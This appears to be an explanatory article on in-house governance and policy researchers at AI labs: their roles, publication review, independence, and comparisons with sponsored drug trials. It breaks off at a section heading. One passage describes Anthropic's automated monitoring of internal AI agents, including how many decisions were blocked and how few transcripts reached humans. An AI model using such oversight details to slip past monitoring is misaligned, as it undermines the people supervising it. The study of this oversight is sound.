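# Governance and policy researchers inside AI labs: what they do and how independent they are

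## What governance and policy researchers do in an AI lab

Companies that build large AI models also employ a small number of economists, lawyers, social scientists, ethicists and policy analysts. A *governance and policy researcher* is an employee who studies the rules, institutions, ethics, economics or social effects of AI, and whose main work is not building or testing models. These researchers partly study their own employer, which pays them, holds the data they need and usually reads their papers before anyone else. They disagree among themselves, and with their critics, about how independent they can be under those conditions.

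These roles exist largely because the law leaves so many decisions to the companies. A lab still mostly decides for itself how long to test a new model, who gets it first, which uses to forbid and how much to tell the public. Miles Brundage, who had spent six years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* in October 2024 that "much of the decision-making is not determined by regulation". Legislators have passed more rules since, but Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, held much the same view in 2026, when OpenAI hired him to run a new policy team. He argued in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the labs will shape some of the most important governance decisions and may make some of them outright. If so, labs need people on staff who treat those decisions as questions of public policy.

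Access to data is also a practical reason to join a lab. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its account of a pilot with outside researchers that a handful of labs hold most of the data on how people use AI. An economist who wants to know what office workers do with a chatbot can join a lab, rely on the data labs release, or use public datasets that lean towards casual use.

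OpenAI had a policy team that included research scientists by 2018, when Brundage joined. He later became its Head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's loose term for systems about as capable as people across most work. Large technology companies were setting up ethics groups around the same time. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, opened a unit called Ethics & Society in 2017, and Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led a research team on ethical AI at Google itself.

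### Three neighbouring jobs

Governance researchers do quite different work from technical safety researchers, though outsiders often group them together. A *technical safety researcher* studies or changes the behaviour of models by experiment and engineering. For example, OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes its Preparedness team as measuring and forecasting dangerous capabilities and keeping safeguards up to date with them. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relates that the Financial Times reported its disbandment in July 2026 and that OpenAI denies it.) A governance researcher might ask who outside the company should see the team's measurements, or what result should hold back a release.

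The *public policy team*, which some companies call government affairs or global affairs, advocates for the company to governments. Anthropic, for example, describes its Public Policy organisation as working on the areas where the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls, infrastructure investment and protections for people who pay electricity bills. Advocates start from the company's position, while researchers are supposed to start from a question and be open about where it leads. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because they write about the same bills and often come from the same careers. Sarah Heck, who runs Anthropic's advocacy, once worked at the White House National Security Council. Dean Ball, on the research side at OpenAI, previously worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as Axios reported in *AI scholar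 Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

Compliance and product policy staff work with rules that are already in force or soon will be. Compliance staff check that the company meets its legal duties and its own published commitments. Product policy staff write the rules that models and customers have to follow. At OpenAI, a Model Policy team in the Safety Systems group does this work. According to the posting for a *Model Policy Manager*, the team categorises model behaviour and sets the criteria for judging how well a model reasons about safety, in fields such as mental health and the safety of teenagers. Governance researchers are more likely to study what the rules should be and who should write them.

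People often cross these lines, so the definition depends on a person's *main* work. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, for example, studies how people think, work and relate to one another when they use Claude, and also uses its findings to create new tests and change the model's behaviour, as the company explains on the team's page, *Societal Impacts*.

### The work and what comes of it

The least visible product is advice to executives and the board. By the end, Brundage's whole job was to tell them how ready the company was to handle far more capable systems and how ready the world was to govern them. His advice stayed inside the company, but when he left he published a short version, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and neither was the world. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, and that being *on track* to be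 ready is a separate matter. As this episode suggests, an adviser can be blunt in private and the leadership can agree with him, but an outsider has no way to find out what the company did about the advice.

Work on deployment rules is better documented. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which the company invites outsiders to attack a model and report the faults they find. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists what customers may not do with Claude. In its account of its voluntary commitments, the company says it regularly revises the policy as it learns more about how people use its models, so research on use can lead to new prohibitions.

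A *system card* is a report that a company releases with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Brundage's policy research teams drove the first several at OpenAI. Technical staff supply much of a card's content, but what to disclose about a product, and in how much detail, is a policy question.

Most of the work the public sees is economic and social research. OpenAI advertises for an *Economist* with a doctorate and a strong background in econometrics to write academic papers, technical reports and briefings for government and industry; the pay includes company equity. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's economists published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked American adults and Anthropic's own staff the same questions. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level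 discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least four fifths of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The survey is useful, and only Anthropic could easily have surveyed its own staff, but it is a poor test of independence because nothing in it obviously hurts the company.

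Some of the economic research is close to market research. In December 2026 OpenAI's economists published *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of how business customers use the company's most capable reasoning models. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to those models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. Across 19 departments, such as engineering and marketing, use of the top models tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of that department's tasks. The correlation was 0.34, which the economists acknowledge leaves most of the variation unexplained. Both labour economists and sales directors could use these figures.

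Other projects concern the company's own conduct. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience that his team wants to find out whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he did not know whether this was possible (*Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). He described the work as part of a wider effort to weigh any public harm from Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests.

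The last of the main products is published proposals for regulation, which can be hard to separate from advocacy. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI argues that labs should be required to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of its successors. The argument accompanies a long set of measurements of how coding agents have changed OpenAI's own research. In April 2026, OpenAI also published economic proposals in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. In August, it announced grants to 14 projects at independent organisations to test and challenge those ideas, in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Paying outsiders to criticise a proposal is what a research group would do, but OpenAI filed the announcement under Global Affairs, the name of its advocacy arm.

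### Where the teams sit

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs whose teams supply most of these examples, have arranged them differently.

| Company | Team | What it studies | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strategic Futures | Long-range policy, proposals for legislation, governance inside the lab | Answers to the Chief Strategy Officer, Jason Kwon; OpenAI lists its vacancies under Global Affairs |
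| OpenAI | Economic Research | Jobs, productivity, growth, how customers use the models | Moved under the Chief Economist in 2024; OpenAI lists its vacancies under Finance |
| Anthropic | Societal Impacts | How people use Claude and how it affects them | The Anthropic Institute, under the co-founder Jack Clark |
| Anthropic | Economic Research | Effects on workers, firms and the economy | The Anthropic Institute, under Clark |
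| Anthropic | Public Policy (advocacy, for comparison) | Positions the company already holds | A separate organisation under Sarah Heck |

The headings on OpenAI's careers page may not show who manages a team. The company lists its advertisement for a *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* under Global Affairs, and in it likens the team to "an internal think tank". But Ball says he reports to Kwon, and he counts the Global Affairs staff among the colleagues his team will work with, which suggests a separate unit. Ball's account is better evidence of who manages whom, because a heading may reflect a budget line or convenience. The Finance label on the economists' vacancy calls for the same caution. When OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor, as its first Chief Economist, it gave him a remit of growth, jobs and long-run trends in the labour market, which finance departments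 don't usually cover.

At Anthropic the formal separation is clear, though the company did not name the person Clark reports to when it announced the Institute. The Institute also houses the Frontier Red Team, whose members are technical safety researchers by the definition above. The organization chart alone does not show how much a manager's position affects what researchers can say.

### How a study gets from question to release

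In a pilot in the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups run their own projects on its usage data: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Each worked from roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups used the same tool as Anthropic's own teams and went through the same legal and privacy review, so the pilot shows in unusual detail much of the process that an employee's study follows.

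A study begins with a question, and management can stop it at this stage without leaving any record. Anthropic (2026) says that it drew up the Institute's research agenda with staff from across the company and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose mission is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. Some of the agenda's questions are awkward, such as whether AI companies, in partnership with government, could slow the spread of AI in particular sectors of the economy, and whether the public would gain if they did. However, publishing the agenda does not commit the company to hiring people to answer these questions.

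Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited what researchers can see of users' conversations. At Anthropic, a researcher types a question into a tool called Anthropic Insights, such as what kind of guidance a user is seeking. Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but not the conversations themselves. OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, which its economists wrote with David Deming of Harvard, had similar safeguards. A Harvard summary quotes the paper as saying that no member of the research team ever saw the content of users' messages. United Nations University adds that the researchers worked in a "data clean room", where they could run only pre-approved queries and got results only for groups of 100 or more users.

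These precautions protect people who typed private things into a chatbot, and few would want them removed. They also let someone other than the researcher decide which queries may run. An executive who disliked a project could refuse it at this point on privacy grounds, and it would be very hard to show that privacy was not the reason. The precautions can also make the results less reliable. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Its own staff reword their questions many times over several weeks to deal with this. The outside groups could not, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review, so they practised on a public collection of chats that turned out to differ a good deal from Claude's real traffic.

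Then the results go to review, before much of a draft exists. In the pilot, Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, but kept most of those that showed what people had tried to do in breach of its rules. The changes affected less than 5% of categories and of conversations in each study, and the company told the researchers what it had changed and why. The intervention was narrow and had a sensible reason, but readers know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

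*Publication review* is the company's internal approval of research before release, and it is management's most direct chance to change, delay or block a text. The programme manager for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team coordinates "internal review and approval processes" for research and other public work, dealing with Legal, Communications and Global Affairs, among others. Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thinks it reasonable for a company to have some. But he also cited them as one reason he left. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people checked its output from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the topics he cared about. His account plausibly explains how review tightens without anyone intending to suppress anything, as each new reviewer adds another legitimate concern.

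The partners in Anthropic's pilot had stronger protection. According to the appendix that describes their agreements, Anthropic's right of review covers only four matters: users' privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It has no other say in the content, and the partners may publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is the ground most open to interpretation, since the company could dispute the method behind almost any unwelcome result. Even so, researchers can hold the company to a contract that names four grounds. The agreements cover only outside partners, not Anthropic's own staff.

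The company chooses when to release a study and writes the announcement. OpenAI presented its study with Deming as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation through which economists circulate new work. OpenAI said in the same post that the spread of ChatGPT "underscores our belief that access to AI should be treated as a basic right", which no analysis of chat logs could establish. People who read only the announcement got the finding and the company's political view in the same paragraph.

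Some writing by employees skips part of this route. Ball says that nobody at OpenAI has approval over his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and that he would have turned the job down otherwise. He allows for exceptions, such as lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans. For his team's blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) instead gives notice that posts express their authors' views and not OpenAI's. *The future of the firm*, an essay by Asirvatham and Mokski about how AI may change companies, carries a similar note. Elliott Mokski has also written on OpenAI's behalf, as an author of the December study of business demand, which came out as the work of OpenAI Economic Research. Readers can't tell from these notices whether anybody had to approve the text first.

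### Four freedoms

People who argue about whether these researchers are "independent" often mean different things by the word. It covers at least four freedoms, and a researcher can have one without the others.

1. Freedom to choose the question. Brundage had too little of it by the end, when he found no time at OpenAI for several topics that he thought important.
2. Freedom to reach any finding. An economist has it if she can conclude that her employer's product is costing young people their first jobs, and no manager sends her back to redo the analysis until the effect disappears.
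3. Freedom to publish the finding. Ball has it for his newsletter, within the exceptions he lists.
4. Freedom to keep one's job afterwards. A researcher has it if a paper that embarrasses the company costs her neither her post nor her next promotion, and her team still exists a year later.

Brundage could evidently tell the board that the company was not ready, but the limits on what he could publish were one reason he left. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot are in almost the opposite position. They chose their own questions, have a written right to publish, and receive no salary from Anthropic, but they would need its consent to see the data again.

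## The case for doing policy research inside the lab

Defenders of in-house policy research start with access. An economist on Anthropic's staff, for example, does not have to apply for the company's data each time she has a new question. Anthropic made the argument for access in the agenda that its internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, published in May 2026. The company had long held that good safety research requires close contact with the most advanced models, and it now says the same of research on security, the economy and society. Employees can see how a new model changes their colleagues' jobs before customers have it, and they can study, at least in aggregate, how customers use the models already on sale.

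An employee can also object to a launch while the plan is still easy to change, whereas an outside critic usually first sees the product when it is released.

The argument about culture is harder to test. Brundage reasoned that because the law leaves so much to a company's employees, it matters a great deal who they are and what they say to each other. He thought that every product release influences how the public sees AI and how governments regulate it, and that the habits a company forms now may be hard to undo once its systems are far more capable. In the post announcing his departure, he still advised many or most people who could work at OpenAI to do so.

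But he did not think the argument covers all policy research. He wrote that some kinds are better done outside the labs, and that this is true more often of policy research than of safety and security work. He also saw no large gap in 2024 between what the labs had internally and what the public could use, which weakens the claim that insiders see what is coming before others do. That observation is probably out of date. A chart of engineers' output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks separate dates for when staff got Claude Mythos Preview and when the model was released.

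The best outside support for the access argument comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a high degree of access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers. The most informative evidence was therefore inside the company, and people who rely on published material were working without it.

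METR's staff, though, saw the evidence without being Anthropic employees. The access argument therefore supports letting someone in to study these companies, but doesn't show that the company has to employ them. In practice, however, Anthropic decides which outsiders may enter and for how long, while its own researchers are already there.

### The record at OpenAI

OpenAI's Policy Research team is the obvious place to test these claims. Brundage led the team and later its successor, AGI Readiness. By his account, Policy Research's publications covered the social effects of language models and AI agents, the regulation of the most advanced systems, and *compute governance*, which means steering AI by controlling the specialised chips it runs on. The Economic Research team began under Pamela Mishkin as a sub-team of AGI Readiness. Much of this work could have come from a university, since writing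 a paper on chip supply chains, for instance, does not obviously require working at OpenAI.

External red teaming and the first system cards are better evidence for working inside the lab. Outsiders can attack an unreleased model only if the company gives them access, and only the company can publish a system card with its own test results on launch day. If policy researchers inside the lab brought about these practices, they did something outside critics could only have asked for.

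The system cards are public, but the claim that Brundage's teams started the red teaming programme and drove the first cards rests on his word. He made it in half a sentence of a farewell post, qualified with "in my view", when he had good reason to be generous to people whose team was about to break up. Still, the claim is modest, and he made it under his own name where dozens of former colleagues could have corrected him, so it seems reasonable to believe him on that much.

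When Brundage credits his teams, however, he does not name a launch that they delayed or a model that OpenAI changed because of what the red teamers found. A system card can describe a risk at length without delaying the release. It is also unclear what would have happened without the policy staff. Anthropic publishes system cards too, which may be because OpenAI's researchers set an example, or because customers, journalists and governments were pressing every lab to publish them.

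There is also testimony that senior people can get round a pre-launch review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a video deposition in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, which reviews models before release. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

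This is one witness's account in a bitter case, and Murati now runs an AI company. But she gave it under penalty of perjury. If she is right, the board's review depended on whether the chief executive chose to respect it. Murati could also check his statement much more easily than a policy researcher several levels below her could have. Working at the lab before a launch gives an employee a chance to intervene, but how good that chance is depends on who is required to listen to them.

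### The Anthropic Institute

The Anthropic Institute is the largest current test of doing policy research inside a lab. Anthropic announced it on 11 March 2026 (Ekpotu, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*). Its leader, co-founder Jack Clark, became Head of Public Benefit after more than five years as head of public policy. The Institute began with about 30 people, and Clark expected that number to double every year (Field, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, The Verge).

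Anthropic formed it by merging three teams: Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, whose technical staff test the limits of what models can do in fields such as hacking and biology. The company also planned new groups on forecasting AI progress and on AI and the legal system. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind who had moved to Yale Law School, joined to lead the legal work.

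The other founding hires included two economists, Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig. Korinek took leave from the University of Virginia to study how very powerful AI could change the nature of economic activity. Hitzig had left OpenAI after it decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Anthropic gave her the task of connecting its economic research to model training and development. Her job is close to ideal for someone who accepts the case for working inside a lab, since a university economist has no training process to connect their research to.

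The Institute's stated purpose is to use information that only the builders of advanced AI have and to report "candidly" on what it learns. Anthropic also promised that the Institute would talk to workers and industries facing displacement, and that what it heard would affect how the whole company acts.

The Institute is separate from Public Policy, the advocacy organisation, and does different work, but the two have ties. Clark was the company's chief advocate until he took over the research, and Anthropic describes Societal Impacts as "working closely" with its policy team and with Safeguards, the staff who guard against misuse. Some of this contact is useful, because a finding about misuse ought to reach the people who write the rules. But it also means the advocates may know of a finding, and have views on it, well before the public does.

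The Societal Impacts team aimed to publish awkward results before the Institute existed. In December 2025, The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* reported that the team had nine members and no direct counterpart at OpenAI or Meta. The team's leader, Deep Ganguli, saw his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that technology companies have reasons not to publicise, and sharing them with the leadership and the public.

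Field asked Clark what would happen if the Institute's researchers found something that made Anthropic look bad. He answered that the founders have similar values about disclosure, and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed the week before that transparency is important even when it causes public relations trouble. He also pointed out that Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a legal form that allows directors to pursue goals other than profit. None of this requires the company to publish any particular result.

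Clark's commercial argument is more interesting. He told Field that "people tend to buy trust" and called the company's spending on safety, including studying and reporting on it, a profit centre. If he is right, Anthropic has a selfish reason to pay for candid research and even to accept some embarrassment. That reason holds only while candour wins more customers than the findings drive away, so it is weakest for the most damaging findings.

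Anthropic's researchers have published steadily since the launch. A week after it, Societal Impacts released *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. That project must have begun before the Institute existed. *Cadences*, an Economic Index report, sampled Claude use by the hour for the first time to find out when people turn to it and what they produce. In July 2026 the company published *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, which sets out the questions for a $200 million fund for external work on preparing society for AI's economic effects.

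Only the company has the logs needed to study hourly patterns of use, but some of this research didn't need an insider. Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff worked with David Roodman, an independent researcher, to review the evidence on worker retraining programmes, using studies anyone can read.

The user study also shows how research can serve the company's image. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, drew on it in her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). She described a lawyer in India who had feared Shakespeare and began reading *Hamlet*, and a worker in Colombia who could cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. The researchers may well have done nothing to invite this, but the company is free to pick the results it likes best.

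### Two studies that needed company data

The Institute's most substantial publications so far concern Anthropic itself. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, examines how much Claude has sped up the development of new Claude models. It begins with public benchmarks such as CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. An outsider could have compiled those figures, but benchmarks don't measure whether a lab is working faster, so the researchers turned to internal records.

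The researchers found that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The researchers warn that the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality. In March they also polled 130 employees from the research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

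A more inventive test assessed judgement. The researchers searched records of real work sessions and found 129 moments when a human colleague had set off in an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. The judge preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

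The test used only moments when the human had chosen poorly, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, though it depends on trusting one version of Claude to grade the others. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the test, since it required private records of researchers at work, including their mistakes.

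Outsiders can still dispute how the company interprets such numbers. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, discusses the fourfold estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. The piece quotes Anthropic as estimating that AI research would progress twice as fast only if the productivity boost were roughly ten times larger than the one observed. Its author guesses that a fivefold speed-up in researchers' labour would be enough.

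Redwood guesses that if employees really were working four times faster, overall progress would already be almost twice as fast as before. If that is right, either the employees overestimated their gains or Anthropic was too reassuring about overall progress. Redwood thinks better measurements would be hard to get but feasible, though for now the people who can take them work at Anthropic.

In September 2026 the Institute tried a more systematic method in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Researchers drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. They sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did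 each kind of task. A separate Claude then rated each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated with people, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Claude, Anthropic's own product, was rating its own importance. But no outside group could have sampled the underlying records without Anthropic's permission.

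The study also covered the supervision of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked over a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Anthropic presents these figures as a measure of its oversight, though a sceptic could reasonably ask whether human review of about 50 transcripts a week is enough.

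In a sample week in July, about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI itself. According to IT之家, the company added that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model, so the percentage does not capture the whole effort. That is a fair point, but 6% is still probably the least welcome number for a company that promotes itself on safety.

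The finding about Claude's share of the work is more ambiguous. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. This was good publicity for a company that sells AI to programmers and was preparing to list its shares. But critics used the finding too. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who questioned what sort of company Anthropic had become. The list includes Claude's leading role in 26% of development tasks and the company's heavy internal use of computing power to speed up AI research.

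So the Institute can publish numbers that the company's critics find useful, which counts in favour of doing policy research inside the lab. But five days before the study came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, and Anthropic noted in the study that the numbers would probably shift if such coordination happened. Figures that show AI research speeding up may alarm the public, but they also support Amodei's case for a slowdown. Publishing a result that hurt both Anthropic's sales and its political argument would be a harder test of the Institute's independence.

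### Evidence of influence

Besides their claims about publishing, defenders say that insiders change what the company does. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the people who claim the influence or from their employer. Ekpotu thinks the Institute's success depends on whether its findings "are allowed to change what Anthropic actually does".

Anthropic promised in the May agenda that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and gave two illustrations. The first is releasing data the company would otherwise have kept to itself, such as the Economic Index. The second is changing how it releases technology, with analyses of cyber threats feeding into initiatives such as Project Glasswing, in which Mythos Preview has searched important software for security flaws. Sharing data is valuable but requires little of the people who run the business. Project Glasswing looks like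 a more significant decision, but cyber threats are the Frontier Red Team's field, so the example is better evidence of the influence of technical safety researchers than of economists or social scientists.

The evidence on whether the Societal Impacts team's findings change Claude is mixed. Anthropic says they do, but according to a published summary of *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, the team struggled to make sure its findings directly influenced product development. The summary is thin evidence, and it dates from before the Institute. Both accounts could be true if only some findings influence the product.

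Defenders can reasonably reply that good advice often prevents mistakes, which leaves outsiders nothing to observe, and that companies have legitimate reasons to keep internal discussions private. It would be unfair to conclude that Brundage's advice had no effect just because outsiders can't see one. But they would also see no effect if executives had listened politely and changed nothing, so the lack of a visible effect isn't evidence for either side.

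An outsider who knows only that a launch was late cannot tell whether the cause was a policy researcher's argument, a technical test, or a shortage of computing power. When Dario Amodei answered Calvin's criticism, he listed "delaying Mythos" among the decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic in some way. Zvi agrees that they did, but believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to make them, including some the public could not easily see.

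A dated memo would help to separate these explanations if it showed that a researcher recommended the delay before management decided on it, and ideally that management had wanted something else. The record of the decision would also have to list the researcher's argument as a reason. Companies could release these documents a year or two later, once the product plans in them had lost their commercial value.

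Changes to rules would be even easier to document. Each time Anthropic revises its Usage Policy, it could name the study that prompted the change and say when the researchers reported it. Readers could then compare the finding with the old and new wording. This would not reveal the advice the company rejected, but it would replace a general assurance with specific cases that people could check.

Confirmation should also come from someone other than the researcher or the company. Daniela Amodei wrote in the *2026 Public Benefit Report* that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" Anthropic's progress towards its mission "on faith". The report is the company's own assessment, with a closing commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Experts told Boston 25 News for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the company's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure its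 benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects "the real test" to come when public benefit becomes costly.

Murati's account of the safety board became public because Musk sued, and lawsuits are a poor way to bring such information out. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Anthropic says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like those in the September study. If Anthropic added it to their duties, they could also use that access to compare what the policy researchers recommended with what the company then did.

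## The case that an employer's policy research cannot be independent

AI companies hold the data and decide who may study it, which defenders of in-house policy research take as a reason for researchers to join them. Critics reply that anyone who joins then depends on an employer with a stake in the answer. Brundage said that wanting to be "less biased" was one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI.

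According to this argument, an employer can bias its policy research without anyone lying. Suppose a lab employs an economist who could study whether young office workers are losing jobs because of chatbots. Evidence of job losses might put off customers or bring on regulation, so the lab has an interest in what she finds. It chose her from a pool of applicants and approves her projects, and it might sincerely prefer a study of how much time chatbots save. If she studies job losses anyway, the lab decides which records she may query, when the paper comes out and what the announcement emphasises. Even if every paper the lab publishes is accurate, someone who reads them all could still come away with too rosy a view of chatbots' effects.

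Managers may not have to intervene, because employees can anticipate what would be unwelcome. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper about letting outsiders check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules, discusses why staff might hold back when a reviewer questions them. Its reasons include legal exposure and collective rewards, such as a rise in the company's market value. OpenAI's economists receive company equity, so they share in that reward. This account is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than measurement.

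Critics make three complaints, and each needs different evidence. The first is that findings are biased, so studies give wrong answers. The second is that the choice of questions is biased, so the published answers may all be right while nobody studies the awkward topics. Peer review may catch a wrong answer, but referees see only the papers submitted to them, not the topics researchers avoided. The third is that readers who can't tell a sound study from a biased one have to discount both.

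Some invented numbers show how much this can weaken the evidence from a sound study. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots are destroying junior jobs. If independent studies get the answer right 80% of the time, one that reports no losses should make the reader 80% confident that there are none. If in-house studies report no losses 95% of the time when there are none, and 60% of the time when there are some, the same finding from an in-house study should raise the reader's confidence only to about 61%, however carefully the economist worked. But if an in-house study reports losses, the reader should be about 89% confident of them, which is more than an independent study would justify. For the same reason, Anthropic's unwelcome report that 6% of its research computing went to safety is easier to believe than its reassuring figures.

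### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on biased findings, because researchers there can compare thousands of similar studies with different funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pools 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

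The reviewers expressed most differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that an outcome was equally common in both groups.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
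| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.34 means, for example, that if 50 in every 100 studies with other sponsors reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 in every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too imprecise to show a difference.

The industry studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, such as how patients were assigned to treatments and how many dropped out, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss whatever produces the gap. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the reviewers think a sponsor can influence a study through the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective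 reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. For instance, an otherwise faultless trial can compare a new drug with too low a dose of its rival.

At least part of the gap also has a more innocent explanation. Companies presumably prefer to pay for large trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, and nobody assigns sponsors to drugs at random. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called its evidence of bias "definitive", which seems too strong, since the review rates the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality. The pattern also does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a later review of surgical trials, counts 11 earlier studies in surgery. Five found a link with sponsorship and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically.

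Lundh and colleagues studied sponsorship, which is a looser tie than employment. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers industry employees, whose position is closer to that of a lab's own staff. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with at least one industry author and 78.8% of those without. When industry analysts alone had handled the data, the figure was 92.7%, compared with 87.4% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Employee involvement is therefore associated with favourable results, but it is hard to tell whether it causes them, because companies may assign their own staff to the trials they expect to succeed.

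### Tobacco and the choice of questions

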